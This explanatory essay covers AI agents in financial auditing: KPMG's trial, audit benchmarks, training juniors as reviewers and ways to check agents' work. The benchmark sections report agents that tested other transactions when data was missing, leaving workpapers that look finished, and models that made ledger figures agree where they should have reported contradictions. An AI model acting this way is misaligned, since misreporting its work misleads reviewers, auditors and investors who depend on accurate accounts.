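FAMSyst followed fixed rules to do one narrow task. AI agents are more general programs that use a language model to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that KPMG had tried using more than 100 agents for a whole audit while its accountants carried out the normal one. The company being audited was in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London.

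### The KPMG trial

The agents worked in every phase of the audit. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings, according to *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026). Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months. KPMG did not use the results to sign off on the company's accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

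Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents went deeper than the accountants in several areas and asked "better questions" about the client's finances. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* (Ingham, 2026) reports her saying that AI can test all of a company's data where auditors used to take samples, which may be one reason the questions were better. Suppose an auditor matches 60 of the appliance maker's 6,000 invoices to shipping documents and finds one mismatch. The auditor can ask only about that invoice. An agent that matches all 6,000 might find 90 mismatches, 70 of them for one distributor in December, and ask about the distributor. That is a better question, though the mismatches may have an innocent explanation.

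Staff did much of the work, setting the agents' objectives, giving them information from previous audits and reviewing their output. An auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, calls the results mixed and reports that KPMG cannot yet run the system on thousands of audits. Burnet also said that few companies have clean enough data for it. KPMG plans to extend the trial to up to 20 larger audits.

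Her main evidence that the agents did well is that their audit agreed with the normal one in most cases. Nobody had seeded the accounts with errors, so nobody knows how many misstatements they contained, and two audits that miss the same misstatement will agree. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the result, and the trial covered only one company.

Two audits of the same accounts could reveal more than whether they agree. If the accountants find *n*₁ misstatements, the agents find *n*₂ and *m* of these are on both lists, then a rough estimate of the total is:

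*total ≈ n₁·n₂ / m*

Suppose the accountants find 20 misstatements, the agents find 18, and 15 are on both lists. The agents found three quarters of what the accountants found, so their 18 are probably about three quarters of the total, which would be 24. The two audits found 23 between them, so they probably missed one. But this estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and KPMG's were not, because accountants directed the agents and supplied the earlier audit information. Searches that share information tend to miss the same misstatements, which makes the estimate too low.

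PwC has also tested AI on whole audits in parallel with its staff, Daily Pioneer reports. EY has rolled out agents across its global audit operations and keeps people "in the loop", according to *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. KPMG is adding agents to Clara, the audit platform that more than 95,000 of its auditors use, according to The Trusted Professional's *KPMG Further Integrates AI Agents Into Its Audit Platform Clara*. None of these reports measures how many misstatements the agents catch, which researchers would need accounts with known errors to test.

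### Language models and planted errors

In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted errors in financial statements from S&P 500 companies. They gave the statements, along with invented transaction data, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both now long out of date. Both models correctly identified which statements contained errors. In statements with a single error, GPT-4 found the wrong entry 74% of the time. It completed the whole job, including citing the accounting standard and correcting the statement, only 4% of the time.

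Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, planted contradictions, such as an invoice total that does not match its line items, in bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements. Six newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, detected a contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and correctly identified its type in 994 (72%).

In the same study, the researchers checked each model's work by replaying its accounting entries through a ledger program and telling the model where its balance sheet did not match those entries. In three models this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models became worse at identifying contradictions in the documents, by 13 points in one case (which could be chance) and 52 in another. The feedback seems to have led them to make the figures agree when they should have reported that the documents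 contradicted each other.

Fraud looks much harder to detect. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 294 passages from company reports that American enforcement cases later showed to be misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4% of them as misleading, and the best of eight models flagged 24.5%. Because every passage was misleading, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test gives no false-alarm rate. The models were also given only the passage. Without shipping records to check, an experienced auditor might also accept a false claim that strong demand lifted sales.

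### Eleven models on ordinary audit work

The most useful test for this purpose, *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), covers routine work. It contains files for six fictional companies, with an average of 179 documents each. Eleven models filled in 45 workpapers eight times. Auditors wrote or checked the correct answers and chose about ten points in each workpaper to grade. A workpaper passed only if every point was right.

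Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69% of the time and getting 96% of individual points right. These figures are consistent, because a model that gets each of ten independent points right 96% of the time will get all ten right about two thirds of the time. The averages below cover all eleven models.

| Workpaper | Auditors' estimate of the time by hand | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the accounting entries | 2–4 hours | 94.5% |
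| Money owed to suppliers | 4–6 hours | 68.2% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56.1% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54.2% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52.1% |
| Tests of risky entries | 6–10 hours | 16.9% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 7.6% |
| Money owed by customers | 6–10 hours | 4.2% |

The models did worst on the longest workpapers, which include the accounts that companies most often overstate. They were fast on all the workpapers, with median times of seven to twelve minutes, but the auditors' time estimates leave out senior review and corrections. There is no human pass rate for comparison, though auditors would also fail some workpapers if they had to get every graded point right.

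Several of the researchers work for Modus, an audit software company, which has an interest in showing that agents are useful and that auditors still need tools to supervise them. The companies in the study are invented, and the agents could not ask a client for a missing document.

Auditors who examined the failures found four recurring kinds. Agents added information without considering what it changed elsewhere, such as a column total. They looked in the obvious document and concluded that a detail did not exist when a fuller document contained it. They relied on the client's own records when a bank statement was available. When the information for a test was missing, they tested something else instead of leaving the item open. For example, an agent that should have examined transactions after the year-end had none to examine, so it documented work on current-year transactions. The last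 kind is harder to review because the workpaper looks finished.

FinBalance shows a similar problem. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong supporting documents for 52% of the entries it recorded with the right accounts and amount. A reviewer who checks only the amounts would miss these errors.

Huang and colleagues also had ten models review and correct completed workpapers. For each workpaper, all ten started from the same draft, written by a randomly chosen model. Only 29% of the drafts passed before review.

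| Model | Pass rate starting from a blank template | Pass rate after correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.2% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 33.3% |

Every model improved the drafts on average, though some workpapers got worse. But the stronger models in the table produced fewer passing workpapers by reviewing drafts than by doing the work themselves. Each model reviewed the 45 workpapers only once, so a gap of ten points is only four or five workpapers and may be due to chance. If the gap is real, a flawed draft may bias the reviewer, much as an initial explanation made it harder for auditors to switch to another. The study did not test human reviewers on these drafts.

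Companies can use the same technology to prepare their accounts. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine models on bookkeepers' and accountants' tasks, such as posting transactions and reconciling accounts. The best model met 56% of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts. If a company and its auditor both relied on the same model, it might misread a contract the same way for both, much as an accountant auditing their own work might repeat a mistake.

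### Starting as a reviewer

New auditors used to start with the tests that AI agents now do. The University of Waterloo's *Automation isn't replacing auditors, it's rewriting the job description* summarises a study of this change, in which researchers at Wilfrid Laurier, Waterloo and York universities interviewed 27 audit professionals at leading Canadian firms. Software has taken over data entry, cross-checking figures and preparing summary sheets. Staff auditors now interpret its output, look into the exceptions it flags and talk to clients earlier in their careers.

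Krista Fiolleau, a professor at Waterloo, welcomes this because nobody wanted the lost tasks. Yet the study also found that chances to learn on the job are shrinking as more people work remotely and firms send smaller teams to clients. The university suggests that its work placements help fill the gap. It has an interest in promoting them, but a placement does give students time to learn before a firm charges clients for their work.

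In Journal of Accountancy's *How will accountants learn new skills when AI does the work?*, Carl Mayes of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, argues for training people as reviewers from the start. He says that supervising a procedure requires understanding it but may not require years of doing it. His example is vouching, which means checking recorded transactions against documents such as invoices. He argues that a new auditor should learn what invoices and purchase orders are and why auditors compare them with the ledger, and can then supervise a program that does the comparing. Theresa Richardson, a partner at the accounting firm Withum, says her firm is passing work down from senior to junior staff so that the junior staff learn faster.

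Mayes's proposal is close to the understanding rules that Bonner and Walker taught their students. Those students also needed practice and feedback, so explaining vouching to recruits is unlikely to be enough. Elizabeth Mason, who runs High Rock Accounting in Arizona, says graduates can explain lease accounting but cannot set up the spreadsheet when asked to record ten leases. With AI they could produce advanced work quickly, but Mason fears "they may not be able to review it".

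Trainees disagree about what they lose when AI takes over routine work. ICAEW's *AI* (2026) quotes Erin James, who says she learns nothing from typing out a bank statement and still has to analyse it. Chris MacDonald, another trainee, would happily do fewer bank reconciliations but worries about juniors checking AI output too early and approving something wrong. Both could be right, because routine work includes both typing, which teaches little about errors, and reconciling, which teaches more. In *Where Do Your First-Years Get Their Reps Now?*, Staut (2026) asks firms to work out what else each task provided before they remove it.

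ICAEW also reports that 68% of those surveyed in its research on mid-tier firms expect AI to reduce the need for some early-career roles. The four largest firms have already hired fewer juniors over the past two years, but ICAEW notes that offshoring and general cost-cutting also played a part. If the forecast is right, firms will have fewer people to choose from when they need future reviewers.

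Several people propose using simulations to replace the practice auditors lose when AI does the testing. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* argues for this, though Thomson Reuters sells products to accountants. David Wood of Brigham Young University has built a virtual warehouse where students open boxes, question simulated staff and look for control failures. He also has students teach an "ignorant" AI until it can pass a quiz. These exercises give students practice and can give them feedback. A trial comparing their graduates with auditors who had done the routine work would be stronger evidence than endorsements from the people who built them.

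### Errors that change with the model

More and more people outside auditing also review work done by AI. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, argue that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck moves from producing it to checking it. Auditors have a century of practice at checking other people's work, so their experience is a natural place to look for lessons. How well those lessons transfer depends partly on whether what reviewers know about errors stays true long enough to be worth learning.

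People's accounting errors usually change slowly. Auditors in the American and Norwegian samples, taken over a decade apart, attributed errors to staff problems about equally often. New rules can change the pattern, as the lease standard did in Singapore, but auditors know when a new rule takes effect and can study its text.

Models change much faster. Four of the studies above, published between June and September 2026, used OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra. Results can also vary widely between settings of the same model. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of workpapers at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, 44% at medium and 71% at the highest. A reviewer who had learned how often it fails at one setting would badly misjudge how often it fails at another. Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, likewise warn that results from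 their fraud-detection system may not hold after a change of wording or a model update.

Some patterns seem to last. All eleven models in FinancialAuditBench, from eight developers, scored below their own average on revenue and on money owed by customers. These may be the hardest workpapers, but a reviewer can use the pattern whatever its cause. Trainers could also teach reviewers the four kinds of failure as categories before showing them any errors, as Bonner and colleagues did with audit objectives. It is unknown whether these categories will fit next year's models.

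A firm can also test a new model before using it, which it cannot do with a client's new bookkeeper. Running Claude Opus 5.5 eight times on all 45 workpapers would cost about $1,200 at the study's average of $3.30 a run. Making the test cost more, since auditors spent more than 1,100 hours on it.

### Rare errors and false alarms

When AI searches for misstatements, the reviewer's workload depends on how rare the misstatements are. Kadir and colleagues tested this by comparing several small language models with the fixed rules that auditors commonly use, on an artificial ledger of 5,000 entries, 50 of them anomalous.

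| Method | Anomalies flagged, out of 50 | Normal entries flagged, out of 4,950 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

These shares are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper itself reports higher precision, such as 0.53 for the rules, apparently because it averages the results for anomalous and normal entries. Better models clearly save reviewers time. But if only five of the 5,000 entries were anomalous and Mistral's error rates stayed the same, 28% of its flags would be right. Testing every entry also produces many more false alarms than testing a sample. A junior whose first job is to clear them may learn mainly that flags are harmless, much as auditors learn that most of their suspicions turn out to be harmless.

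People who review an AI's work currently encounter mistakes often. A person who reviewed 200 of Claude Opus 5.5's workpapers a year would see about 62 with a graded mistake, while an auditor may work for decades without encountering a fraud. This gives the reviewer plenty of practice, provided someone points out the mistakes they miss. If the model failed 1% of the time, the reviewer would see only two a year. Reviewers therefore get less practice as models improve, and the accountants at AccComp stopped checking software that was nearly always right.

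### Finding out what the reviewer missed

On live audits, a person reviewing AI's work gets no better feedback than an auditor does. If the reviewer approves a workpaper in which the agent tested the wrong year's transactions, probably nobody will point out the mistake. Reviewers can get better feedback in practice work. FinancialAuditBench's grading program colours each graded cell to show whether it is right and adds the reason. A firm could have trainees review agents' workpapers and then show them the coloured version, so that they get feedback with explanations within minutes.

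AI can also supply some of the feedback that managers have no time to give. Wood describes a tool that automates part of spreadsheet review, so that junior staff can find and fix problems before a manager sees the work. However, Kadir and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, even when auditors find them useful. Matthew Laurenti, an assistant manager quoted by ICAEW, questions trainees about their results even when the results are right, because those who have relied too heavily on AI cannot explain them.

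*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) concerns people who use AI agents to probe generative AI systems for faults, which is "auditing" in a looser sense than the financial one. The researchers asked four practitioners what they would need before acting on the findings. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce it, and they thought someone must evaluate the auditing agents themselves. Four people is a very small sample, but financial auditors ask much the same of a colleague's workpapers.

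### Doing the work again

An auditor who doubts a bank reconciliation can re-perform it. A person reviewing an agent's work can have the agent redo it for a few dollars, but the agent may repeat its mistake. Of the 45 workpapers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 20 on all eight attempts, 19 on some and six on none. Comparing attempts could alert a reviewer to many of the 19. It would help less with the six that never passed if the attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

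Redoing the work by hand is a more independent check, but it uses up some of the time the agent saved. If a workpaper takes eight hours by hand, redoing one in ten adds an average of 48 minutes per workpaper. Reviewers also need to still be able to do the work themselves. Mark Babington of the UK's Financial Reporting Council told the *Financial Times* that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what the machine produces, so they cannot leave the checking to the supplier.

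Most reviewers will instead work from a record of what the agent did. KPMG's system logs every interaction, down to the character, with the time. Kim and colleagues argue that even with a complete record, reviewers must still work out which actions matter for a conclusion. Their system, LEDGER, links each claim to the actions and checks that support it. The auditors who worked with Huang and colleagues similarly complained that the agents' workpapers covered at length how the agent had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed.

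Auditors can also check an AI agent's work against outside records, because banks, customers and suppliers record the same transactions. A reviewer who compares the agent's cash figure with the bank statement checks both the client's records and the agent's work, without redoing the workpaper. Someone reviewing an AI's legal argument or research plan may have no such outside record, and would rely more on their own ability to do the work.
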